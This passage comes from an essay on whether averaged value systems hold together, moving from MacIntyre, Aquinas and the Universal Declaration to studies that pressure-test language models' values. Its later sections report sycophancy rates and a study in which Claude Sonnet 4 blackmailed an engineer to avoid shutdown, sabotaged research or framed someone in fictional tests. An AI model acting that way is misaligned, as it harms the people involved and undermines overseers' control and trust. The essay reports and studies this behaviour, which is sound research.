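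MacIntyre's argument starts from practices, his term for complex shared activities such as chess, medicine or architecture. Each has goods that people can obtain only by trying to do it well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* retells his example of a child who plays chess to win sweets and so has every reason to cheat. Once the child wants what only chess can offer, cheating defeats the purpose, so the child has a reason to be honest. MacIntyre defines virtues as the qualities people need to achieve such goods, to seek a good life as a whole, and to keep their community's traditions going.

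Moral rules also need a purpose. As Murphy, Kallenberg and Nation (2003) explain in *Virtues and Practices in the Christian Tradition*, Aristotle's scheme had three parts: people as they are, people as they would be if they fulfilled their purpose, and rules for getting from one to the other. Anyone who knows that a watch is for keeping time can say, as a matter of fact, that an inaccurate watch is a bad one. Enlightenment philosophers gave up the idea of a human purpose but kept most of the rules. They had to justify those rules by appealing to human nature as it is, which the rules had been meant to correct. Hume tried to base morality on the passions, Kant on reason and Kierkegaard on sheer choice, and MacIntyre thinks all three attempts failed.

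He compares what remained to the Polynesian taboos. Islanders told Captain Cook's crews that certain things were forbidden but couldn't explain why, and in 1819 King Kamehameha II of Hawaii abolished the whole system. Rules that have lost their reasons may therefore look solid until someone powerful challenges them. (The Hawaiian case is less tidy than this, since a chief named Kekuaokalani died later that year leading a revolt in defence of the old rules.)

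MacIntyre concludes that modern moral disputes never end because the two sides start from fragments of different schemes and share no standard for choosing between them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* includes one of his examples, the disagreement about justice between John Rawls and Robert Nozick. Each reasons well from premises that the other rejects.

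An average profile seems even more vulnerable to this criticism than modern morality is. Hill people can say why grown children must stay at home, and River people can say why they needn't, but an average score of 4.6 comes with no reason. The example of Rawls and Nozick limits the argument, though, because each of their positions is coherent on its own. If MacIntyre is right, people who hold different fragments can't persuade one another, but it doesn't follow that someone who holds several must contradict themselves.

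Deep disagreement also occurs among people who did not inherit fragments of older traditions. Meléndez (2012), in *MacIntyre's After Virtue and the Disagreement about Disagreement*, points out that by MacIntyre's own account, Athenians disagreed radically about the virtues before Aristotle had founded a tradition that could be lost. MacIntyre's complaint must therefore be about disagreements that nobody can resolve, and these may be rarer than he suggests. Modern societies did eventually settle whether people may own slaves and whether women may vote, although MacIntyre could reply that force and self-interest were much of the reason.

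### Stout's odds and ends

The philosopher Jeffrey Stout replied in *Ethics after Babel* (1988) that people have always assembled their moral languages from parts. He calls this bricolage, French for making what one needs out of whatever is lying around. His examples of people who did it well include Thomas Aquinas, Thomas Jefferson and Martin Luther King.

Stout contrasts bricolage with "moral Esperanto", his name for systems such as Kant's that try to stand above every tradition. Ludovik Zamenhof, who grew up among hostile communities of Jews, Poles, Germans and Russians in Białystok, designed the original Esperanto as a second language for everyone, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *A Language for Idealists*. But *Forester, Bricoleur, and Country Bumpkin* (2008) cites the political theorist Michael Walzer's remark that Esperanto is closer to European languages than to any others.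 An average computed by formula resembles Esperanto more than bricolage because nobody picks its parts for a purpose, and it can have the same hidden bias towards whoever supplied most of the material.

Stout also thinks that MacIntyre underestimates how much the two sides of a moral dispute share. Stout relies on the philosopher Donald Davidson's argument that we can't translate what other people say unless we agree with them about a great many things. If so, people who understand each other well enough to quarrel about justice already have common ground. Stout believes that modern societies have a thin consensus of this kind, made up of moral platitudes and a widely understood "Creole dialect" of human rights.

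Quirk, in *Stout on Relativism, Liberalism, and Communitarianism*, accepts much of this but doubts that platitudes settle anything. Two people can agree that nobody may do evil to promote good. If one cites this principle against a terrorist attack on an unjust regime, the other may answer that killing people who passively support tyranny isn't evil. To make progress, they need either more specific shared principles or similarly trained judgment, which people acquire by living and working together. An averaged value system could easily pass Stout's test and fail Quirk's, because the statements that most traditions accept tend to be general.

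Alan Donagan, a Kantian, raised a different objection when he reviewed the book for the London Review of Books. On questions like abortion, the available odds and ends include the principles of both sides. Some of these principles conflict, so the full set can't support any answer. This objection would defeat a method that has to keep every part, as averaging does, but a bricoleur can discard some of them.

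MacIntyre later softened his position. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he argued that liberalism had become a tradition, though it began by rejecting tradition in the name of universal reason. Stout later argued more admiringly that democracy is a tradition. According to *Beyond Theologies of Resentment* (2006), he considers it richer than either Rawls's followers or their critics tend to recognise. So even if modern morality began as a collection of fragments, a few centuries of argument and practice may have made it into a tradition.

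### Aquinas between Aristotle and Augustine

Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century friar, is the hardest case for the view that mixed traditions can't cohere. He had trained in both Augustine's Christian theology and Aristotle's pagan philosophy, which conflicted on important points. MacIntyre became a follower of Aquinas partly because he found him "in some respects a better Aristotelian than Aristotle" (quoted in the review of *Ethics in the Conflicts of Modernity* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*).

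Aquinas combined Aristotle's philosophy with Christian teaching without averaging them. Aristotle held that the world had always existed, and Christians held that God had created it with a beginning, which leaves no halfway position. Aquinas argued that philosophy couldn't prove either claim, so Christians were free to accept a beginning on faith. Aristotle also placed human happiness in this life, while Augustine placed it in the next. Aquinas answered that people can have incomplete happiness here and complete happiness only with God. His answer keeps much of both views, but it depends on a distinction between incomplete and complete happiness that averaging them would not have produced.

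The form of his writing also helped. Aquinas usually began with the strongest objections to his view, then gave his answer and replied to each objection. His students therefore learned both his positions and how to defend them. MacIntyre stresses that each answer was only the best one reached so far, which left later thinkers room to revise it.

Scholars disagree about whether this was bricolage. *Forester, Bricoleur, and Country Bumpkin* argues that it wasn't, or at least that Aquinas didn't recommend bricolage to others. A bricoleur consciously surveys the available materials and chooses among them. For Aquinas, someone with a virtue such as chastity mostly judges rightly without consulting principles, because the virtue has become second nature. The chapter compares this person to a forester, who has learned to see patterns in the trees that other people miss. If that's correct, the mixing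 was deliberate, but the people who lived by the result no longer had to think of it as a mixture.

The synthesis was not secure at first. In 1277, three years after Aquinas died, the bishop of Paris condemned a long list of propositions associated with Aristotle's influence, and many people thought Aquinas had gone too far in the same direction. But the Dominicans, his own order, instructed their members to promote his teaching, and the Church made him a saint in 1323. In 1879 Pope Leo XIII called for a revival of his philosophy. People still argue about how much goodness he allowed to pagans. According to Commonweal's review of a book by David Decosimo, Decosimo thinks Aquinas shows Christians how to learn from "outsiders" like Aristotle as well as "insiders" like Augustine. It is hard to say how far the synthesis lasted because it was coherent and how far because friars, universities and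 popes supported it.

### Akbar's disciples

The Mughal emperor Akbar ruled much of India from 1556 to 1605. In the 1570s he built a hall for religious debates, where Muslims of several schools eventually argued with Hindus, Jains, Zoroastrians and Jesuits. In about 1582 he began to enrol disciples in what later writers called the Din-i Ilahi, or "divine religion". It combined Sufi devotion to a master with reverence for the sun and light, restraint in eating meat, and tolerance of all faiths.

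Few people joined Akbar's Din-i Ilahi. The usual list has fewer than twenty prominent members, only one of them a Hindu. Akbar's general Man Singh reportedly told him that he was a Hindu and would become a Muslim if ordered to, but knew of no other religion. Akbar's son Jahangir continued some of the discipleship rituals for a time, but no lasting community formed.

Many historians doubt that Akbar meant to found a religion, and think he wanted a circle of nobles bound to him personally. Much of the evidence, including the story about Man Singh, comes from Badauni, a courtier who detested the project. If Akbar never sought ordinary converts, their absence is weak evidence about whether his mixture of beliefs could have lasted. The case does show how much a mixture can depend on one person. The disciples had no clergy independent of the emperor, and they didn't raise children in the new faith.

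### How children settle a new dialect

Children also play a large part in forming new dialects. When speakers of several dialects settle in one place, a new dialect often emerges within two or three generations, a process linguists call koineization. The settlers mostly keep their old speech, with some compromises. Their children hear many competing forms and may speak quite differently from one another. Children born later converge on one set of forms.

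New Zealand English is the best-documented example, because in the 1940s broadcasters recorded old people whose parents were among the first British settlers. Their accents differed widely, even among people who had grown up in the same town, and combined features that nobody in Britain combined. The next generation sounded much more alike. In 2004 the linguist Peter Trudgill argued that, for each feature, the form most settlers had used usually survived, though a minority form could survive instead if it was simpler or more natural. Other linguists give more weight to prestige and local identity.

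If Trudgill is right, New Zealand English is very close to what you would get by taking the most common variant of each feature among the settlers' dialects. No settler arrived speaking it, yet it has been stable for over a century and nobody finds it incoherent. This is the best historical evidence that people can come to share a combination of traits that no one had at first.

Children seem to remove some of the inconsistency in a language as they learn it. In experiments that Carla Hudson Kam and Elissa Newport published in 2005, adults learned an invented language in which small grammatical words appeared unpredictably. They tended to reproduce the inconsistency in roughly the proportions they had heard, as a mixture would. Children were more likely to impose a regular pattern, even one they hadn't heard.

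But accents are easier to mix than values. Pronouncing the *h* in "house" doesn't commit anyone to a particular vowel in "dance", so the majority choices for separate sounds can't contradict each other, as majority views on obedience and arranged marriage can. Speakers also practice constantly with one another and don't have to justify how they pronounce a vowel.

### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

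The United Nations tried to write down values that very different traditions could share. Its General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948 by 48 votes to none. The Soviet Union and its allies abstained, as did South Africa and Saudi Arabia. In *The Ironic Tragedy of Human Rights*, Blattberg describes the declaration as above all a response to the Holocaust. Many of its supporters therefore had a recent and terrible example of what they opposed.

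Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher who took part in a UNESCO inquiry into human rights, recalled someone's surprise that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had drawn up a common list of rights. They replied that they agreed about the rights as long as nobody asked them why. Maritain thought this was good enough for practical purposes, since people can reach the same rule from different starting points.

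He also predicted that liberals, communists and others might accept the same list but would rank and limit the rights differently. States soon did so. When the United Nations turned the declaration into binding treaties in 1966, it needed two, one for civil and political rights and one for economic, social and cultural rights. The United States ratified only the first, and China ratified only the second.

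Objections to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights have continued. The Carnegie Council notes that the theologian Hans Küng compiled a declaration of duties in 1993 because he found talk of rights too individualistic, and that Islamic and Asian leaders have also published declarations of responsibilities. Blattberg points to the many mass murders since 1948. Still, governments that violate the Universal Declaration usually deny the violation or plead special circumstances, and few openly reject the whole list. The declaration has kept this modest stability for more than 75 years without an agreed foundation.

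### Costly rules in American communes

MacIntyre hoped that small communities could keep moral life going until better times. Nineteenth-century Americans founded many small communes, and their records allow a rough test of what keeps a new way of life together. Most of these communes weren't averages of older traditions, but like any newly assembled value system, they needed members to keep cooperating when they could have left or shirked.

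In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) counted the constraints and rituals that 83 of these communes imposed on their members, such as giving up alcohol, meat or private property. They were testing the theory that accepting demanding requirements shows commitment, since someone who only wants free meals is unlikely to accept celibacy. Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer, but among secular communes extra requirements made no detectable difference.

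Causation could partly run the other way, since a commune that survives has more time to accumulate rules. But later work gives some support to the contrast with secular groups. *Cost do not Explain Trust among Secular Groups* (2018), by Shaver, DiVietro and colleagues, compared 11 secular groups, including four American fraternities that demand a lot of their members. Among the fraternities, differences in these demands didn't explain differences in trust. The researchers suggest that secular groups lack repeated rituals tied to supernatural beliefs. Sosis worked on both studies, so they aren't fully independent.

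*Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (Bader, Mencken and Parker, 2006) cites an earlier study of 143 American communes active between 1776 and 1900, which found that 63% of the religious communes lasted ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones. One proposed reason is that members of a religious commune expect their main reward after death, so a bad harvest doesn't discredit the project. Another is that doctrine gives religious leaders an authority that secular leaders have to earn.

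Bader and colleagues then tested this on 454 modern communes and found that religion had no significant direct effect on which of them survived from 1995 to 2000. Larger communes, older communes and those that owned their land did better. This is evidence against assuming that religion by itself makes communes last, but it's weaker than it looks. The researchers took their communes from a directory that left out monasteries and Hutterite colonies, which are among the strictest and most durable religious communities. They also controlled for age, so if religion helps communes grow old, part of its effect will show up as an effect of age.

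### What a new mixture lacks

These cases suggest several ways a composite could be weaker than an established tradition. One is that its holders may not share reasons for their values. The governments that voted for the Universal Declaration agreed on a list of rights, but when two rights conflicted, they had no common account of what the rights were for. People in a tradition with a shared purpose can at least argue about which answer serves that purpose.

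A composite may also lack anyone to uphold it. The Dominicans upheld Aquinas's teaching, whereas Akbar's depended on Akbar himself. Enforcement needn't involve punishment, and in a village it may consist only of people knowing that their neighbours will notice a breach. An averaged value system lacks even this informal enforcement until some community adopts it.

Henrich, an anthropologist who studies how beliefs spread, connects displays of sacrifice, such as fasting or walking on hot coals, with deep commitment to a group's values. He argues that people are more willing to adopt a belief if they have seen others make sacrifices for it. Hill children have watched their parents stay at home to nurse a grandparent, but nobody has seen a person live by an averaged score of 4.6.

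An averaged value system lacks practised answers to objections, which may be its least visible gap. Members of an old tradition have heard most of the standard objections to it and know the usual replies, even if they couldn't have invented them. Someone who adopts a computed position will meet each objection for the first time. The Hill people's replies won't help much, because they defend a duty that the average has weakened. Borrowing replies from all three communities would be worse, because the River people's best arguments are arguments against the Hill people.

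### Support from several traditions

The case for the opposite view relies on the idea of an overlapping consensus, which John Rawls developed in the 1980s and 1990s. In such a consensus, people with different religions and philosophies support the same principles of justice, each for their own reasons. Rawls distinguished this from a truce, which each side will break once it is strong enough. An overlapping consensus should survive a shift in power because each group believes in the principles.

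Having several reasons for a principle makes it more robust, but only under some conditions. Suppose a duty to care for the old rests on three reasons, and each has an independent 20% chance of no longer persuading people within a century.

| What the duty needs in order to survive | Chance that it survives |
|---|---|
| A single reason, as in a tradition that has only one | 80% |
| Any one of the three reasons | 99.2% |
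| At least two of the three | 89.6% |
| All three | 51.2% |

A person who accepts all three reasons can lose two and still believe in the duty. If three communities hold one reason each, the duty's survival depends on how many of them must support it. It is safer than it would be in a single tradition if two are enough, but much less safe if all three must consent, as a treaty might require. Having three reasons will also help very little if they aren't independent, for example if moving to cities weakens all of them at once.

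Rawls's idea also supports averaging less than it seems to. An overlap contains only what every tradition already accepts, whereas averaging produces a position on everything. In the invented region, everyone agrees that somebody must look after old people who need it, and each of the three communities could defend this in its own way, but none would defend a score of 4.6 for the duty of children. Rawls insisted that his principles were not a balance struck between existing doctrines, and he called a theory built that way political in the wrong way.

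A defender of averaging could correctly reply that some averaged positions are also overlaps. If every tradition condemns murder, their average will too, and every tradition's reasons will support that part of the composite. Such agreement may cover much of ordinary morality. Averaging is doubtful where the traditions disagree and the result is a position none of them holds.

### Computed averages and lived syntheses

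In the mixed traditions that lasted, people tested the parts against each other. Aquinas looked for conflicts between Aristotle and Augustine and worked out a distinction to resolve each one. Children in New Zealand dropped speech forms that their playmates didn't use. Delegates to the United Nations spent about two years arguing over the wording of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Averaging involves no such testing, so it can keep combinations that people would quickly abandon if they tried to live by them, especially where workable value systems don't form a convex set.

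People could start with a computed average and revise it. After a few generations they might have a good tradition, but it could be far from the original average, and its quality would be due mostly to the revisions.

This evidence comes from only a handful of cases, and choosing others would change the conclusion. Caodaism, which Vietnamese founders created in 1926 from Buddhist, Taoist, Confucian, Christian and other elements, still has more than a million followers. Designed mixtures would look much more durable if Caodaism replaced Akbar's circle as the example. Esperanto also still has speakers, including some who learned it from their parents. Mixed traditions are easy to overlook, either because they failed and left few records or because they have lasted so long that they no longer seem mixed.

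Most new movements of any kind also fail. If 83% of secular communes closed within ten years, the collapse of one emperor's religious circle is little evidence against mixing in particular. A fair test would follow many mixed and unmixed movements from their founding, as the commune studies did for religious and secular ones, but nobody seems to have done this. Language models allow quicker experiments, since researchers can challenge a model's stated values thousands of times in an afternoon.

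## Evidence from pressure tests: whether models keep their values when pushed

Researchers can put pressure on a model's values by changing the situation, contradicting the model, arguing with it or tempting it to misbehave. These tests measure how often the model's answers change and what changes them. They don't show whether averaged values are weaker than a real tradition's, because nobody seems to have compared the two under equal pressure.

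In one of the closest designs, from *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), one model tries to change another's answer to a moral problem, either with facts or by appealing to the other model's values. An experimenter could try this on four copies of one model. Two would learn a single tradition's positions, and two would learn the average of several traditions' positions. One copy in each pair would also learn reasons for its positions, though someone would have to invent the reasons for the average. The results would show whether averaging itself weakens values or does so only because it leaves out the reasons. Until someone runs such an experiment, the evidence about averaging is indirect.

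### Hardship, norms, danger and rank

Changing only the language of a questionnaire is a mild test, and models pass it. When Huang and colleagues gave models a Chinese version of their values questionnaire, every model's profile correlated at least 0.95 with its profile from the original version.

Changing the situation has more effect. The 625 invented backgrounds that Zhang and colleagues used when they mapped models' values were also a pressure test. Each background combined economic conditions, social norms, risks to the community and social hierarchy, with five levels of stress for each (5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625). The researchers compared each model's scores on the ten Schwartz values with its scores when it had no background. For each value and each kind of stress, they fitted the formula

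size of shift = χp − γp²,

where p is the level of stress, from 0 to 1. A large χ means that a value moves easily when stress is low, and a large γ means that the effect soon levels off as stress rises.

Norms significantly affected eight of the ten values, and hierarchy affected six. Power, stimulation and hedonism moved most overall, while universalism and benevolence barely moved. Power moved even though Schwartz and Bardi found that people nearly everywhere rank it near the bottom. This counts against the idea that models' values are weakest where their sources disagree.

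Power may not shift so easily, though. In a separate analysis of two small models, prompts shifted benevolence by 0.60 in Llama 3.2 and 0.52 in Qwen2.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, but shifted power by only 0.17 and 0.33. Zhang and colleagues describe power in these models as deeply rooted. The shifts they report for power are all close to multiples of one-sixth, which suggests that the score is based on only about two questions. If so, one changed answer would move the score a lot. Because the formula counts a shift in either direction as sensitivity, random variation could then make power look easier to shift than it is.

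Reasoning step by step before answering made models somewhat steadier. Their overall sensitivity fell 12%, from 1.58 to 1.39. (Zhang and colleagues give the drop as 8%, but the ratio of 0.88 they use elsewhere also implies 12%.) Sensitivity to hardship, norms and hierarchy fell by 10% to 14%, but sensitivity to danger rose by 13%. Reasoning also shifted the models' values slightly, raising hedonism and achievement the most.

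### Three rounds of contradiction

A user can also simply tell a model that it is wrong. Sycophancy is the tendency to respond by dropping a correct answer or adopting the user's opinion. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 200 questions, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Each conversation began with a plain question. The user then pushed a wrong answer or a particular opinion three times, first asking whether the model was sure and finally demanding a direct confirmation. In some conversations the user only repeated the claim, while in others the user also claimed expertise, said that everyone else agreed, expressed despair or tried one of several similar tactics.

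The table shows the share of conversations in which the model ended up endorsing what the user pushed for, excluding those in which it agreed from the start.

| | Simple facts | Hard logic puzzles | Contested policy | Personal choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.0% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 38.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.5% | 19.2% | 2.3% | 44.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 3.6% | 35.9% | 8.5% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4% | 12.5% | 16.8% | 91.0% |
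| Qwen3.5 | 0.7% | 13.3% | 21.4% | 94.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.0% | 57.8% | 6.6% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 3.1% | 55.3% | 51.4% | 97.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.9% | 28.1% | 2.3% | 99.5% |
| All eight models | 1.3% | 29.7% | 13.1% | 77.0% |

On puzzles, the models gave in mainly when they couldn't check the user's claim. They accepted a wrong answer 6.4% of the time when a single clue was enough to refute it, and 48.0% of the time when refuting it took 12 or 16 clues. On hard puzzles, a model gave in 3.5% of the time on those it could reliably solve and 35.5% of the time on those it couldn't solve. When Yang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning at its maximum, both solved nearly all the hard puzzles and never accepted a wrong answer.

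Personal choices have no correct answer to check. Maximum reasoning lowered Claude Sonnet 5's rate on these choices from 44.2% to 25.2% but left GPT-5.6 Luna's almost unchanged, at 89.6%.

Many of the questions about personal choices were trivial, so the 77% is less alarming than it looks. One was whether to wind down with a warm bath or a slow walk, and if a user keeps saying they want the bath, a sensible friend would agree. Others were closer to moral questions, such as whether to mute a draining friend or tell them directly.

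The policy questions covered abortion, euthanasia, guns, immigration and online speech, but they don't quite measure how firmly models hold values either. Developers train many models not to take sides on such subjects, and a model that declined to choose all three times counted as holding firm. The low rates therefore mostly show that models are good at staying neutral. The study had only five moral dilemmas, too few to show much about how models defend a moral position.

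In 84.0% of the 2,453 conversations that ended in agreement, the model first gave in after a single push. Another 9.3% took two pushes, and 6.6% took all three. The choice of tactic hardly mattered. Plain repetition worked 15.0% of the time, slightly more often than fallacious arguments (12.9%) or emotional appeals (13.2%). A model that gives in to "are you sure?" has done so without being given an argument. These conversations therefore barely test whether a new composite value system lacks practised replies to serious objections, the weakness that the history of mixed traditions suggests.

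Not every change of answer is a failure. In a small set of conversations, Claude Sonnet 5's support for the user's personal choice fell from 85% to 30% when the user's mood turned from joy to despair, a shift that might lead a good adviser to reconsider too.

### Arguments that changed people's minds

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared how models and people respond to real arguments. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, users post an opinion, invite others to challenge it and mark the replies that changed their minds. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had persuaded the poster. Eight models then played the poster and judged each reply separately.

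The models' judgments matched the posters' only slightly better than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored from 0.079 (GPT-4o mini) to 0.178 (GPT-5.5). Some models were also much easier to persuade than others. The published error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 about a third. The researchers chose the pairs so that the posters had accepted exactly half of the replies, which means the study can't show whether models are easier to persuade than people.

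Different kinds of replies persuaded people and models. Replies that brought in new material were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade models, which favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Purely emotional replies persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24%, though only about 1% of replies were of this kind. Signs of credibility, such as expertise or personal experience, had more influence on models than on people.

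Chen and colleagues found that models agreed with people to a similar degree on claims about values, facts and policies, with no consistent tilt towards accepting or rejecting replies. This suggests that models' values are not especially fragile, since one might otherwise expect models to give way more readily on moral claims than on factual ones. But the models were defending a stranger's opinion, so this is only weak evidence about the values they express as themselves.

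A model's role greatly affects how readily it accepts an argument. When asked to predict, as outside observers, whether a reply would persuade the poster, the same eight models all became more sceptical. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance rate fell from about 80% to about 20% for the same arguments.

### Values taught with their reasons

Developers want a model's values to hold in situations its training never covered. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic using fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The pressure came from the situation. In one scenario, the agent faced a shutdown and had found evidence of an affair that it could use against the engineer in charge. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests.

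The researchers then gave copies of the model different kinds of extra training. The amounts below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, showing an AI that doesn't misbehave | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million | About 3% |
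| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Training a model on thousands of examples of the right action helped surprisingly little, but adding ethical reasoning to the examples helped much more. Training on examples where the model advised a user facing a dilemma worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas like those in the test, even though the model only discussed the user's dilemma and didn't face it itself. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit. Other experiments found that improvements from similar training survived later reinforcement learning, which is also a kind of pressure.

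This is some of the best evidence that values hold better when they come with reasons. It fits MacIntyre's account of the taboos, which collapsed once nobody could explain them. The puzzles in Yang and colleagues' study also support this, since models that could work out why an answer was right rarely gave it up.

However, the training examples differed in more than their reasons. To get more ethical reasoning, the researchers had told the model that wrote the best examples to oppose deception, respect rules and leave final decisions to humans. A model trained on these examples could have learned those commitments along with the arguments for them. The quality of the advice also mattered. Each answer went through a final rewrite to bring it closer to Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that rewrite, misbehaviour was 19%, barely lower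 than with no extra training. The unrevised answers presumably contained reasons too, so giving just any reasons doesn't seem to be enough.

Kutasov and colleagues also offer an explanation that depends less on reasons. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what its pretraining text leads it to expect of an AI, and much of that text is science fiction about dangerous machines. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a different name, and training on new stories about admirable AIs reduced misbehaviour. These stories often gave a character's reasons, but the researchers acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. So the training may have worked partly by changing which character the model plays.

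Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote on behalf of another Anthropic team that alignment training often generalizes poorly and attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier result, which covered three kinds of temptation and one audit, but it is a reason not to extend that result to values in general. Kutasov and colleagues had themselves found that models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what "you" believe.

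This evidence doesn't show whether reasons would help a model as much in keeping an averaged value system under pressure. Anthropic's constitution is a single document, and its authors could choose reasons that support one another. Reasons borrowed from several traditions might conflict, as the Hill and River people's do.

### Why models give way

Models yielded less often on abortion and immigration (13.1%) than on hard logic puzzles, which have the same answer in every culture (29.7%). This counts against the idea that models give way because their values combine many communities' views, with no single community's convictions to hold them in place. If that were the reason, they should yield most where communities disagree. Training in neutrality may hide some weakness on policy questions, but that training is also evidence of how much developers' choices matter. The models probably learned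 from much of the same public text, yet the rates at which they yielded on policy questions ranged from 0.4% to 51.4%.

Yang and colleagues link yielding to training that rewards answers people like, because people tend to like agreement. This explains why models give in before hearing any reasons, and why Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite became so much harder to persuade as an observer. It also fits a result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which AI agents designed extra training, with runs of about 30 minutes, to correct ten common faults, including sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced each fault, and the improvement carried over to new tests. Since so little training reduced sycophancy, it looks more like a habit than a consequence of where the model's values came from, though training can reduce a fault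 without removing its cause.

A mixture of communities could produce quick concessions too. Suppose a model has learned from the region's 40 Hill people, 35 River people and 25 Coast people. Before the user expresses any view, there is a 40% chance that the conversation comes from the Hill community. Suppose also that Hill people are nine times as likely as the others to insist that grown children must stay at home. If the user insists on this, the chance rises to 86%. Hearing the same claim again adds little, because anyone who has said it once is likely to repeat it. An ideal predictor would therefore make most of its concessions at the first push, even if nobody had trained it to please users.

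Researchers could separate these explanations by testing how often a model gives in to pressure before and after it learns from people's choices. If it gives in just as often before, that stage of training can't be the main cause. Both explanations could also be partly right, with annotators who prefer agreement rewarding a tendency the model had already picked up from its training text.
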